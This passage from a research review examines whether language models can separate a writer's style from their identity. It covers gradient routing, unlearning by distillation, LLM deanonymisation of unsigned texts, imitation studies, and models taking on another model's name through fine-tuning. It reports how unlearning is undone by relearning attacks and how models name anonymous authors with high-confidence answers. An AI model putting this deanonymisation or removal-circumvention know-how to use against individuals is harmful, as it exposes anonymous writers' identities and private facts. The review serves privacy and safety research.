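
Suppose a layer has a thousand ordinary units and ten reserved for Pellow. When the model trains on one of her columns, the developer sets α to 0 on the connections out of the ordinary units and to 1 on those out of the reserved ones. The column still passes forward through all 1,010 units, but the gradient goes back only through the ten. After training, the developer deletes the reserved units.

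Cloud and colleagues first tested gradient routing by removing the topic of forests from a small, 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They added extra units to the model, steered what it learned from certain words in the forest stories into those units, deleted the units, and briefly trained the model on the other stories to repair it. When every forest story was labelled, filtering those stories out of the training data gave the most lasting removal. When some were unlabelled, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but the model became worse at other stories.

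Cloud and colleagues attribute the result to an effect they call absorption. Once the reserved units are useful for forest stories, they also help predict unlabelled forest stories, so the rest of the network has less error to learn from. In another experiment, they steered only the word "California" into a single number of a model's representation, but that number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

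Absorption could help isolate what a model learns about a person, because units reserved for the words "Ruth Pellow" might also learn from passages that only call her the columnist from Hull. But the units might also learn about other columnists, and deleting them would then damage what the model had learned about those columnists too.

A larger test shows that deletion can also damage a model's handling of general text. Cloud and colleagues steered 20 virology-related words into reserved units in a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on general text. They repaired most of this with 32 steps of training on general text, then trained the model on two virology examples to see if the knowledge came back. The loss was still 0.18 higher on virology texts than before the deletion, and 0.03 higher on general text.

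Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method as selective gradient masking. It treats each example according to its label:

- If the label says "remove", the whole network processes the example, but only the reserved weights change.
- If the label says "keep", the program sets the reserved weights to zero while processing it, so the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
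- If there is no label, training proceeds as usual.

Shilov and colleagues first removed Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled to measure how much of it the model learned outside the part to be deleted. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% had leaked. Filtering would have left all of the unlabelled Spanish in the training data. Leakage fell as the models grew, although the largest model was still tiny.

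In a more realistic test, they removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The method made the model worse at biology than leaving out all the biology articles did, or even leaving out those on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well. This is possible because articles on other subjects contain some biology, which filtering by article misses. The method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same performance on general subjects. Relearning the deleted biology took 350 steps of further training, compared with 50 after a standard unlearning method.

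*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) is the largest pretraining study of this kind, with models of up to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues gave a model a large core and a small module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching a module off removes its subject from the model. One training run can therefore produce a general model and a specialist in each subject, which would take five runs with filtering. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since used gradient routing to fine-tune models of up to 32 billion parameters.

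They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict a text equally well. With complete labels, their method was about as good as filtering. When they labelled only half of the data, the model trained with their method scored 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to have lost, and the model trained on filtered data scored 0.85. Neither score is close to zero, because a model that knows no virology can still predict most of the words in a virology paper. A model that had never seen Pellow would likewise predict most of the words in her columns.

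The settings Roland and colleagues used for these subjects may not suit a person. The core also learned from the specialist texts half the time. That is reasonable for weakening a subject, but Pellow might want the core to learn nothing from her. The modules are also large, at about 49 million parameters each in a model of 800 million, so modules for a thousand people would need 49 billion. One person surely needs a smaller module than virology does, and Roland and colleagues found that the separation still worked reasonably well with 20 small modules for different kinds of children's story.

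*LACUNA* (2026) is the nearest test with people. To test whether unlearning methods can find the right weights, it puts personal profiles, with details such as city of birth, into a designated part of two language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. When that part held 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorised the profiles well enough to be useful. At 5%, both did. So a developer can make a network learn facts about people in one part of it, if that part is big enough. The profiles contain none of their subjects' writing, so this doesn't show whether style would stay there too.

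### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) combined removal after training with a new round of training. They first removed information from one model, the teacher, using unlearning. They then trained a fresh model, the student, to reproduce the teacher's outputs, which is called distillation. Any information that remains in the teacher but no longer appears in its outputs should not pass to the student.

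One experiment shows why the separation might have to be made during training. Researchers took a model that knew English and Korean and trained it to match the outputs of a model that had never seen Korean, which it did almost perfectly. But when they trained both models on Korean, the first learned it much faster, so it must have kept something that its outputs didn't reveal. A student that started from random weights and learned from the same outputs was about as slow as the model that had never seen Korean.

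The teachers in the main experiments were models with 100 million parameters. One had been trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and Lee and colleagues removed its Korean. They removed multiplication and division from another but kept addition and subtraction. Students of these unlearned models kept the wanted skills and relearned the removed ones much more slowly than their teachers did, sometimes nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. These experiments, like the others, removed skills rather than knowledge of a person.

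Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They replace its weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, α controls how much of the old model to destroy, and β controls the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus a small random number. More damage makes the removal last better but takes longer to repair. At its strongest, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation.

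The unlearning step works from a small set of examples, so the developer needs labels for only about 0.01% of the training data. Mislabelled data therefore causes much less trouble, although the student model still suffers if the unlearning is done poorly. The results were weaker when Lee and colleagues removed knowledge related to weapons from Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about 2 billion parameters. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88%, perhaps because they could run only a very short distillation.

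A student model copies everything that its teacher still does. If the teacher no longer responds to Pellow's name but sometimes calls readers "you lot", the student will probably learn to do the same. That would suit a developer who wants to remove the person and keep the style, but not a columnist who wants both removed.

### Knowing whom to separate, and finding them

Critics object that a developer has to know in advance whom to separate. Pellow would probably complain only after finding herself in a finished model, and absorption can't help if nobody labelled any of her columns. Two methods largely avoid this problem. Stripping out names treats everybody alike, and distillation can begin after she complains, though it has a major drawback.

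A developer could also train a general model without any of the columnists, then add a LoRA adapter for each one who agrees. Roland and colleagues tested this approach with their four subjects, and it worked about as well as their own method when the labels were complete. But performance generally fell when they attached several adapters at once, and the approach did no better than filtering when half of the labels were missing.

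Finding everything about a person is also hard, because much of it is in other people's writing. Readers quote Pellow in letters, and a rival paper has profiled her. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers removed every training sequence that shared a phrase of a given length with certain passages, then retrained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch. The new models could still complete some of the passages word for word. Fine-tuning can even assemble a persona from individually harmless facts, which a filter that checks each fact separately wouldn't catch.

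Leaving one person out can also affect others. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found that when they removed some people's personal details from the training data, the model could start to memorise other people's. Adding details had a similar effect, and in one case made the model memorise about 7.5 times as much of the details already in the data.

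The best reply is that a small residue may not matter. Suppose Pellow's columns come to a million tokens, a fifth of them are unlabelled, and the unlabelled ones leak at the same rate as the Spanish stories. The model would then learn as much from the unlabelled columns as from about 1,300 tokens, or roughly two columns. That is very little to learn a style from, although the rate might be higher for one person, because the reserved weights would have far fewer examples to specialise on. A private fact can be learned from much less text, since one sentence is enough to reveal that she doesn't speak to her brother.

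### Supplying the person at the time of use

A model can still learn an excluded style later, even if the separation during training was perfect. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained an image model on about 9 million photographs after filtering out paintings, drawings and other art. When they checked 10,000 of the remaining images by hand, they found no paintings and only about 70 images with any art, most often a sculpture. They then trained a LoRA adapter on 9 to 50 paintings by one artist. The prompts used a made-up label instead of the artist's name, and a second loss kept ordinary prompts producing ordinary photographs.

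They did this for 17 artists. In a user study, 76% of participants thought the results matched the artist's style better than those of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which had trained on millions of artworks and was given the artist's name. A method that copies the style of a reference picture beat the adapter when that method used Stable Diffusion, so earlier training on art still helped. But the adapter came close enough for Ren and colleagues to conclude that restricting the training data may not be enough to protect an artist's style.

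Voices are even easier to supply, since speech models like the one Kim and colleagues used need only a three-second recording. In text, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about the missing biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. For this reason, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that even exact unlearning is not enough to control what a model produces, and that developers will also need to filter content. Stripping out names may even make it easier to supply missing information in the prompt, since Cohen and colleagues' nameless models used passages there better than ordinary models did.

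A developer can add a defence against material supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing of unwanted text. Models with both defences mostly couldn't answer the biology questions, even when the prompt included the passage. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

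Users can only put into a prompt what they already have or can look up. Anyone can copy three of Pellow's columns, her photograph and a few seconds of her podcast, so leaving her out of the training data does little to protect her style, face or voice. It does much more to protect information about the quarrel with her brother, because a stranger would have to know about it already to put it into a prompt. This protection weakens if the model can search the web and somebody has written about the quarrel online.

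## Does a model that can write in a style know whose style it is?

A model can attempt a new Ruth Pellow column from three unsigned ones in the prompt, even if it never trained on her writing. If it did train on her writing, it might recognise the columns as hers and draw on everything else it had learned about her, even though the user never typed her name.

There is some evidence that if the strongest current models can recognise a person's unsigned writing, they can also imitate that person when given only the name. Models given only writing samples have mostly failed to imitate ordinary people, but the published tests used older models.

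### Naming the author of an unsigned text

Language models used to be bad at identifying who wrote a text. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested a system built on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The system could use both web search and what the model had learned in training. When it listed 20 possible authors for a news article, the list included the real author only 1.2% of the time.

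In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 could name her from text she had never published, including some from high school and some in genres she had never written in publicly. According to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), the snippets were 150 words long, and Claude couldn't identify people who had published nothing under their real names. Claude also identified Semafor's Tom Chivers from a passage in his 2019 book, but this is weaker evidence because the model may have trained on the book.

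Desai and colleagues have since tested the ability on 18,677 texts. They gave each model one text at a time and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. To rule out memorised answers, the researchers used texts that had never been public or that appeared online after 22 September 2026, later than the models' training data.

Most of the texts were anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine learning conference: 15,136 reviews by 3,342 reviewers whose identities never became public. One of the paper's authors could check the answers because he had been the conference's programme co-chair. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon for 38%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%.

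On a sample of 2,000 reviews, Fable's accuracy rose from 55% to 76% when it could choose from the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers. It couldn't have scored above 84% with the list, because some reviewers had kept their names off it.

Machine learning researchers are probably an easy group, since most of them have papers online. Fable did less well with other writers, giving the right username for 31% of 1,258 Reddit comments, all at least 200 words long, and the right author for 32% of 206 new stories and novel excerpts. Its accuracy on Reddit ranged from 79% in a forum about C++ programming to 13% in one about anthropology. It correctly named 26% of the Reddit users at least once.

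Fable's stated confidence was also a useful guide to which of its answers to believe. On the public texts, it stated a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Only 0.3% of its answers named the wrong person with a confidence of at least 80%. Someone trying to unmask an anonymous writer could therefore ignore the low-confidence answers and rely on the rest.

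Refusals don't reliably show what a model can do here, just as they didn't when ChatGPT declined to imitate Stephen King. Fable gave no answer for 323 of the Reddit comments when Desai and colleagues used it through one piece of software, but for only 14 when they used the same model through another.

### Whose writing a model can recognise

The results depend heavily on how much of a person's writing the model is likely to have seen. Outsiders can't search these models' training data, so Desai and colleagues used public activity as a stand-in. Fable identified the author of 2% of comments by Reddit users who had posted nothing else in that forum over a 12-month period, 13% for users with 1 to 50 posts, and 69% for those with more than 500. In fiction, it identified the author of 4% of stories by people with no profile on the book site Goodreads, and of all 34 stories by people whose books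 had over 10,000 ratings there.

A model's own estimate of how well it knew a person was a better predictor of whether it could identify their writing. Desai and colleagues gave each model a name or username, with no text, and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable identified the reviewer for none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0, and for 76% of those by people it rated 3. On Reddit, when an account Opus 5.5 could identify was randomly paired with one it couldn't, the identifiable account had the higher familiarity rating about 89% of the time. Ranking the pair by number of recent posts picked out the identifiable account 78% of the time.

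Stevens (2026), a self-described minor Internet personality, found in *Claude knows who you are* that Claude claimed not to know who he was but reliably named him from his writing. This doesn't contradict the familiarity ratings, because those start from a name and Stevens had hidden his from Claude.

An author's name can also be in the model but hard to retrieve. When Fable reasoned more before answering, its accuracy rose from 8% to 38% for Reddit accounts it rated a little familiar, though there were only about 19 of these. For very familiar accounts, accuracy stayed at about 90% however much it reasoned. A quick test of whether a developer has removed a person from a model could therefore miss a weak identity link.

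Whether a model could identify Ruth Pellow from her writing would depend on her newspaper's archive. If the archive is online and a developer trained on it, 1,500 signed columns are probably enough. If most of it exists only on paper, a model might be unable to name her even though her regular readers could.

### Style or subject matter

A system can identify someone without recognising their style. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tried to identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. A model summarised each person's posts, and the researchers removed names and links. An agent then searched the web for someone who fitted the summary. It identified 226 users correctly and 25 incorrectly. A summary keeps very little of a user's prose, so the agent must have relied mainly on facts such as career history.

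The texts in Desai and colleagues' study also contain clues like these, most obviously when reviewers cite their own papers. Of 1,559 public reviews from scientific journals, 106 did this, and Fable named the reviewer for 80% of them and 17% of the rest. Self-citation is a strong clue, but too rare to explain most of the successes. The 17% also understates what Fable can do with human prose, because a detector labelled about half of the public reviews as AI-written, and models rarely named anybody for those.

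Subject matter is harder to rule out. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords for each of 34 recent papers about language technology and asked it to name two researchers who work on that problem. For 12% of the papers, at least one of the two was an author. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. When Opus was given the full text and asked who wrote it, it named an author for 76%.

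This shows that the topic isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the rest is style. The full text of a paper also contains methods, arguments and citations, and even an abstract contains some of the authors' prose. The journal reviews allow a better comparison. Opus named the reviewer 2% of the time when given the title and abstract of the paper under review, but 28% of the time when given the review itself (leaving out reviews that appeared to be AI-written). So it wasn't just guessing who would review a paper on that topic. Still, it may have recognised some reviewers by their opinions as well as their style, such as a reviewer who complains about sample sizes in every review.

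Rewriting the texts comes closest to separating the two. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice, telling it to make the author's style less identifiable but keep the meaning. The table shows how often Opus 5.5 then named the right author, averaged over the two versions.

| Type of text | Original | Rewritten | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews by six researchers | 41.2% | 15.6% | 62% |
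| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 38% |
| Public journal reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 29% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.3% | 19% |
| Research papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 10% |

The last column is only a rough measure of how much Opus depended on style, because a rewritten text probably keeps some stylistic habits, such as the order in which someone makes their points, and loses some telling details of content. The order of the rows still makes sense, since a research paper contains a lot of technical content that survives rewriting and a peer review contains much less. Opus probably relied on style for a good part of its success with reviews and for little of it with papers.

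The results for stories are more surprising, since one would expect style to matter most in fiction. Opus correctly identified who wrote 32 of 34 stories by people it rated very familiar, and still identified an average of 27.5 after the rewriting. Perhaps famous authors are recognisable by their themes. When Fable correctly attributed a new story to Joyce Carol Oates, its explanation gave the combination of sentence fragments with missing subjects and menacing subject matter as decisive. This is only suggestive, because models' explanations don't necessarily match how they reached an answer.

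Piper's old schoolwork and writing in unfamiliar genres are some evidence that style can be enough to identify an author when the usual subjects are missing. But a model seems to recognise most authors by a mixture of how they write and what they write about. If a developer removed only the facts about Pellow, the model could still use her style as a clue to her name, and it could still use her usual subjects, potholes and the council, if only her style were removed.

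### Imitation from a name alone

Desai and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They gave Opus 5.5 a Reddit username and the name of a forum, and asked for two comments in that user's style. They then showed each comment to Opus 5.5 and asked who had written it. They did this for 565 accounts, which they had already sorted by whether Opus rated the username as familiar and whether it could identify the user's real comments. The table shows how many accounts Opus named from at least one of the two imitations.

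| | Opus could identify real comments | Opus couldn't identify real comments |
|---|---|---|
| Username familiar | 74 of 166 (45%) | 9 of 219 (4%) |
| Username unfamiliar | 5 of 31 (16%) | 0 of 149 |

The 45% is striking because Opus had no samples to copy from. For those 74 accounts, it must have produced something characteristic of the user from the username alone, and that was enough for it to then identify the username.

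The 4% is harder to interpret because the same model was the judge. Opus had already failed to name those 219 users from their real comments, so it would presumably have failed to name them from perfect imitations too. Opus may be better at imitating the people it can recognise, but the gap between 45% and 4% doesn't show this, because the test would have produced a gap like this either way.

Using the same model as writer and judge could also inflate the 45%. If Opus wrongly associated Pellow with seafaring metaphors, it would fill her column with them and might then attribute the column to her because of them, while her regular readers would find it nothing like her. Opus also had no set topic, so it could pick a subject the user often wrote about. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether a model attributes the imitation to the target, not whether a human reader would.

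Even with these reservations, the result is evidence that a general model won't keep style and identity separate without special effort. It doesn't show that separating them is impossible, because Opus learned from text in which usernames and comments presumably appeared together, so it could learn to connect them.

### Imitation from samples

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested imitation without names. They chose the 100 people with the most consistent writing from a collection of reviews by 3,227 Amazon customers. Each model received three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in total, and had to write a new one about a different type of product. Six models wrote 400 reviews each.

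Gupta and Ishihara measured stylistic distance with LUAR-MUD, an embedding trained to recognise authors on Reddit and closely related to the LUAR-CRUD embedding in the STEB benchmark. The distance between two real reviews averaged 0.20 when the same person had written both and 0.37 when different people had. They counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the samples was below 0.265, the cutoff that best separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs. All the real reviews by each of the 100 people were within this distance of one another, so a perfect imitator should nearly always have passed.

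Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. Claude's average distance was 0.38, so by this measure its imitations were about as far from the target as a stranger's reviews would be.

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With a simple prompt, 743 of its sentences exactly matched sentences in the samples. A second prompt told the models not to copy sentences or phrases, but Gemini still produced 690 exact matches. As a baseline, Gupta and Ishihara compared three of each person's real reviews with that person's other three and found 58 exact matches. Gemini also nearly copied a sentence from one customer, who had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part". Gemini wrote "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part".

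Most of the other models reused fewer phrases from the samples than the customers reused from their own reviews. People repeat their favourite phrases, as Pellow does with "you lot", so an instruction not to copy phrases may forbid part of the style. A fair test would have to allow "you lot" but penalise a sentence lifted from last week's column, and a simple count of matching words can't distinguish the two.

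Gupta and Ishihara also found that five of the six models imitated a person more closely when that person's own reviews were more alike. An unusual style made no reliable difference. This is a little surprising if we think of imitation as the reverse of recognition, because an unusual style should make an author easier to recognise.

Earlier models had similar difficulties. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), Wang, Tripto and colleagues asked six models to imitate 400 ordinary writers of news articles, emails, blogs and Reddit posts. Each request included five samples of a person's writing and a summary of a real text by the same person, and the model had to recreate that text in the person's style. A classifier trained on the real writers' texts then listed the five most likely writers of each result. The table shows how often that list included the target writer for Gemini 2.0 Flash's imitations.

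| Type of text | Real texts | Imitations with five samples | Summary only, no samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 94.9% | 92.2% | 87.7% |
| Emails | 79.8% | 59.6% | 28.9% |
| Blogs | 95.5% | 44.3% | 19.6% |
| Reddit posts | 89.7% | 35.6% | 19.1% |

The last column shows that the classifier linked the model's news articles to the right journalist 88% of the time even when the model had seen none of that journalist's writing. The high scores for news are therefore weak evidence that the model learned a journalist's style. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to journalists covering distinct topics, which the summary revealed. In the informal genres, the writing samples helped, but the imitations were still much less recognisable than the person's own writing.

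Wang and colleagues tried between two and ten samples, and the results barely changed. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested up to 20 excerpts and reports that imitation was best with five. Choosing samples on the same subject as the new text made the imitation worse. Averaged over three models, the classifier's success on Reddit fell from 35% to 17%, perhaps because samples on one subject show less of a person's range.

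A user can also supply far more of someone's writing by fine-tuning the model on it. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), fine-tuning on authors' books used 583 times as much text, on average, as putting examples in a prompt. A model that fails with three reviews might therefore still learn the same style from a larger collection, such as Pellow's 1,500 columns.

Other evidence on whether imitations can fool authorship software is mixed. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) found that GPT-4o's imitations failed to fool it with several kinds of prompt. But Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study in which more deliberate attacks, using open models, succeeded up to 78% of the time. Ordinary imitation is easier for the user but gives the model less guidance, because nobody adjusts the output to pass a particular test.

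*PersonalBench* (2026) suggests what may be going wrong. It evaluates 1,000 texts that models generated in the styles of 50 authors. It measures how well a similarity score separates pairs of texts in the same author's style from pairs in different authors' styles, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.918 when both texts were imitations, so imitations of one author were easy to tell from imitations of another. It was only 0.632 when one text was an imitation and the other was an author's real writing.

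A model may have a consistent version of Ruth Pellow and a consistent version of her rival without either being much like the real person. Such a model could still do well at judging its own imitations, which is another reason to be cautious about the 45% in Desai and colleagues' test. *PersonalBench* also compares three kinds of judge, including an authorship embedding and a language model, and finds almost no correlation between their scores. An imitation that scores well with one judge is therefore hardly more likely to score well with another.

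### How to separate recognition from imitation

The successful imitations came from Opus 5.5, and the failures came from models released in January 2026 or earlier. The targets, judges and rules about topic also differed, so these results together don't show that models can imitate only the people they know. Current models may well be better at imitating strangers than the ones Gupta and Ishihara tested.

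A better experiment would use one model and two groups of columnists. The model would be able to name the columnists in the first group from unsigned columns. The second group would have published just as much, but only on paper or after the model's training ended. Both groups should be equally consistent in style, since consistency made people easier to imitate.

The model would then write about the same bus strike for each columnist under three conditions: given only the columnist's name, only three unsigned columns, or both. Regular readers who didn't know where each piece came from would compare the results with a real column and with one in no particular style. A separate authorship program would also assess the results, and another check would look for copied sentences like those Gemini 3 Pro produced.

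The unsigned columns are the most informative condition. If the model imitated both groups of columnists equally well from unsigned columns, it could evidently use a style without identifying the writer. If it did much better with the columnists it could name, it was probably recognising them and filling in the rest from memory. Adding the name would then help little, because the model would already have identified the writer.

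Even this wouldn't show whether the name matters, because the model would also have read far more writing by the columnists it could name. To test that, one could train two models on the same columns but replace the bylines with placeholders for the second model, as Cohen and colleagues did for names in general. If both models imitated Pellow equally well from three unsigned columns, learning her name would not have helped the first model imitate her. The second model might still be able to pick out her other columns from a set of unsigned ones, in which case it would have learned to recognise her without learning her name.

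## Does training on a style carry the identity with it?

Suppose a developer deletes Ruth Pellow's name and everything she says about herself from a thousand of her columns, then fine-tunes a model on what remains. If somebody asks the model whose style it is writing in, it might still answer "Ruth Pellow".

No published test of this seems to use human authors. The cleanest experiments use AI models instead, since they have recognisable styles and can easily produce thousands of answers. In these experiments, a model trained on another model's answers took on a name along with the style when it had probably learned to connect the two in pretraining. But when the answers came from one model imitating another, the trained model mostly took on the name of the model that wrote them, not the one being imitated.

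### Training on Claude's answers

In July 2026, researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday requests from several AI models and from people. They filtered out anything that mentioned AI or gave away who was answering. They then fine-tuned open models with LoRA on one set of answers at a time, and asked each model 22 questions about identity, such as "who do you work for lol", eight times each.

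The main example was OLMo-3-32B, a base model, meaning it had been pretrained but not trained as a chat assistant. After fine-tuning on the human answers, it identified itself as Claude in 5 of 176 replies (2.8%). After fine-tuning on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, it did so in 93 of 176 (52.8%). GPT-4o's answers had a smaller effect. The model identified itself as GPT in 70.5% of replies after training on them, compared with 45.5% after training on the human answers. Answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 made little difference.

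The researchers ran each version only once, so the smaller differences may be noise, but a jump from 5 replies to 93 is hard to explain by chance.

They think the name came from pretraining. The web is full of chatbot conversations, many of which give the chatbot's name. A model trained on them could learn both what Claude's answers look like and that whoever writes such answers calls itself Claude. Fine-tuning would then only have to supply the style. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a general version of this idea, in which a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining and later training selects and refines one of them.

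The best evidence for this explanation is that the fine-tuned models usually got the version wrong, tending to name an older and better-known model from the right family. One large Qwen model, fine-tuned on Sonnet 4's answers, identified itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The filtered answers contained neither name, so Qwen must already have associated something in them with the older model.

The effect was also stronger in students with more recent pretraining data, which makes sense if recent data contains more chatbot text. OLMo-3's pretraining text mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek only about 66,000 times, which fits the weak effect of DeepSeek's answers. This is only a correlation, because nobody pretrained a second OLMo with the chatbots' names removed. Cohen and colleagues' method of replacing names with placeholders could remove them.

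To find out whether style or content caused the effect, the researchers had another model rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in "caveman" English without formatting. An answer about places in Brazil became "Brazil have many cities." They tried this on three chat models that had shown large effects. In two of them, the rewriting removed nearly all the effect. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, 28 of the original 66 percentage points remained, so it was apparently also responding to what the answers said.

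The rewriting test supports style as the main cause, but it is crude. Caveman English is itself a strong style, so it may have pushed the models towards some other character as well as removing the signs of Claude. A rewrite in plain, competent prose would be a better control.

### A name without the opinions

A Qwen chat model trained on Claude's answers often claimed to be Claude but did not adopt Claude's political views. It claimed to be Claude in 40.3% of replies, compared with 4.0% after training on the human answers. When the researchers asked it 20 questions on subjects that are sensitive in China, it asserted the Chinese government's position much more often than Claude and GPT-4o, which almost never did. It called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers to the question about Taiwan, while Claude hedged in all five.

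Fine-tuning can change a model's opinions when the training answers contain opinions. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on economics questions answered with a left- or right-wing slant. The model's views on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste shifted in the same direction. Claude's everyday answers contained little politics to generalise from. A model trained on Pellow's columns about potholes might pick up her name but not her views on nuclear power.

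A claimed name is also an unreliable measure of identity. *who do llms self identify as* surveyed 190 models and found that about 60% gave a name other than their own at least once, and that about 8% of all answers gave a wrong name. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes claimed to be DeepSeek when asked in Chinese. The comparison with human answers in the July experiment controls for most of this noise, but it can't show that the name is connected to anything deeper in the model.

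Such a claim can also disappear within days. On 17 July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 called itself Claude in 4 out of 10 test runs. Three days later, it did so in none of 40, and the testers suspected that Moonshot had changed how it served the model. Moonshot might only have added an instruction, so the missing name doesn't show that Kimi had lost its connection to Claude.

### When one model imitates another

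Claude's ordinary answers are both written by Claude and in Claude's style. The July experiment couldn't show which of these matters, so a follow-up in August 2026 separated them. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered the 1,000 requests while imitating each of the other two. The instruction either named the model to imitate or gave three examples of its answers without naming it. The researchers removed explicit references to identity from the answers and fine-tuned three student models on each of the 12 resulting sets, for a total of 36 fine-tunes.

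The measure of style was a classifier that could tell the three teachers' ordinary answers apart 82% of the time and that gives every text a score for each teacher. When a teacher imitated another model, its answers moved an average of 13.7 points towards that model. The students' answers to new requests moved 10.6 points in the same direction, so the students had learned a good part of the imitated style.

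Training on a teacher's imitation of another model hardly changed which model the students claimed to be. They claimed to be the imitated model only 0.3 percentage points more often than students trained on the same teacher's ordinary answers, with an uncertainty range of −1.6 to 2.2. They still claimed to be the teacher 17.7 points more often than students trained on human answers. A student trained on Claude's imitation of Gemini could therefore write more like Gemini and still say it was Claude.

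This is evidence that the style a classifier can detect and the name a model claims are at least partly separate. If both came from a single general resemblance to Claude, the fine-tunes that changed the writing most should also have changed the claimed identity most, and they didn't.

But the average result is less decisive than it looks because the imitations were only partial. In 35 of the 36 fine-tunes, the classifier still rated the student's writing as closest to the real writer's. So a student that named the model it most resembled would have kept the real writer's name in nearly every case.

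Even if the claims rose in proportion to the style, the expected change would be small. Training on a teacher's ordinary answers raised claims to be that teacher by about 17 points on average. Suppose that this goes with a full change of style, worth 70 points on the classifier's scale. A move of 10.6 points should then raise the claims by

17 × 10.6/70 ≈ 2.6 points

which is barely outside the margin of error.

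Gemini's imitation of GPT-4o was the most successful. Over three repeated runs, the students' writing moved 30.5 points towards GPT-4o, while their claims to be GPT fell by 2.5 points, a change small enough to be chance. This result is much weaker than it would otherwise be because even GPT-4o's own answers had lowered one of the three students' claims to be GPT by 25 points, so an imitation could hardly be expected to raise them in that student.

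DeepSeek-V3.1 was the exception again. When Gemini imitated Claude, DeepSeek claimed to be Gemini considerably less often and Claude considerably more often. The shift was larger when the instruction named Claude than when it gave examples, although the examples changed DeepSeek's writing more. Perhaps Gemini chose different things to say when told to be Claude, and DeepSeek picked up on those.

### A fingerprint that nobody has found

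The researchers who ran the August experiment suggest that some of the real writer's habits may survive the imitation and pass to the student without much effect on the classifier's score. They didn't find such a fingerprint, and they add that the signal might be in the content of the answers instead.

If there was a fingerprint, the name followed a style too fine for the teachers to copy or the classifier to measure. The experiment would then have separated coarse style from fine style, and the result would favour the view that a detailed style identifies its writer. Without a fingerprint, the result favours the view that style and identity can have separate representations.

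There is some reason to expect that training on a style carries traces of identity with it. Gupta and Ishihara found that each model's imitations of Amazon customers clustered separately from the human reviews and from other models' imitations, so a model's own habits evidently survive an attempt to write like somebody else. Habits can also pass from teacher to student. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) finds that students reproduce their teacher's typical sequences of parts of speech, a pattern few people would notice or think to copy.

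Kimi K3 may be a case of this outside the laboratory. US agencies report that Moonshot trained it on data from Claude Fable 5. When Desai and colleagues asked three models, including one of Google's, who had written Kimi K3's texts, all three nearly always answered Claude. But Kimi doesn't use Claude's most obvious phrases much. In one set of tests, openings like "I want to be direct with you" appeared in 88% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and 11% of Kimi's. The comparison is loose because the texts and the Claude models differ. Still, the three models probably relied on something other than the features a human reader would list first.

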